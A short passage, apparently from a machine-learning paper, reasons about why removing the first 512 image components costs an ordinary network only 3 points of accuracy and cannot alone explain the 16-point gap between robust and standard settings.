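However, the ordinary network lost only 3 points of accuracy without these components, so most of their information must also be elsewhere in the image. Their absence alone can't explain the 16-point difference in standard accuracy between the two settings of $t$. Some of the first 512 components may also be too weak for a robust network to use, which would explain more of the difference.
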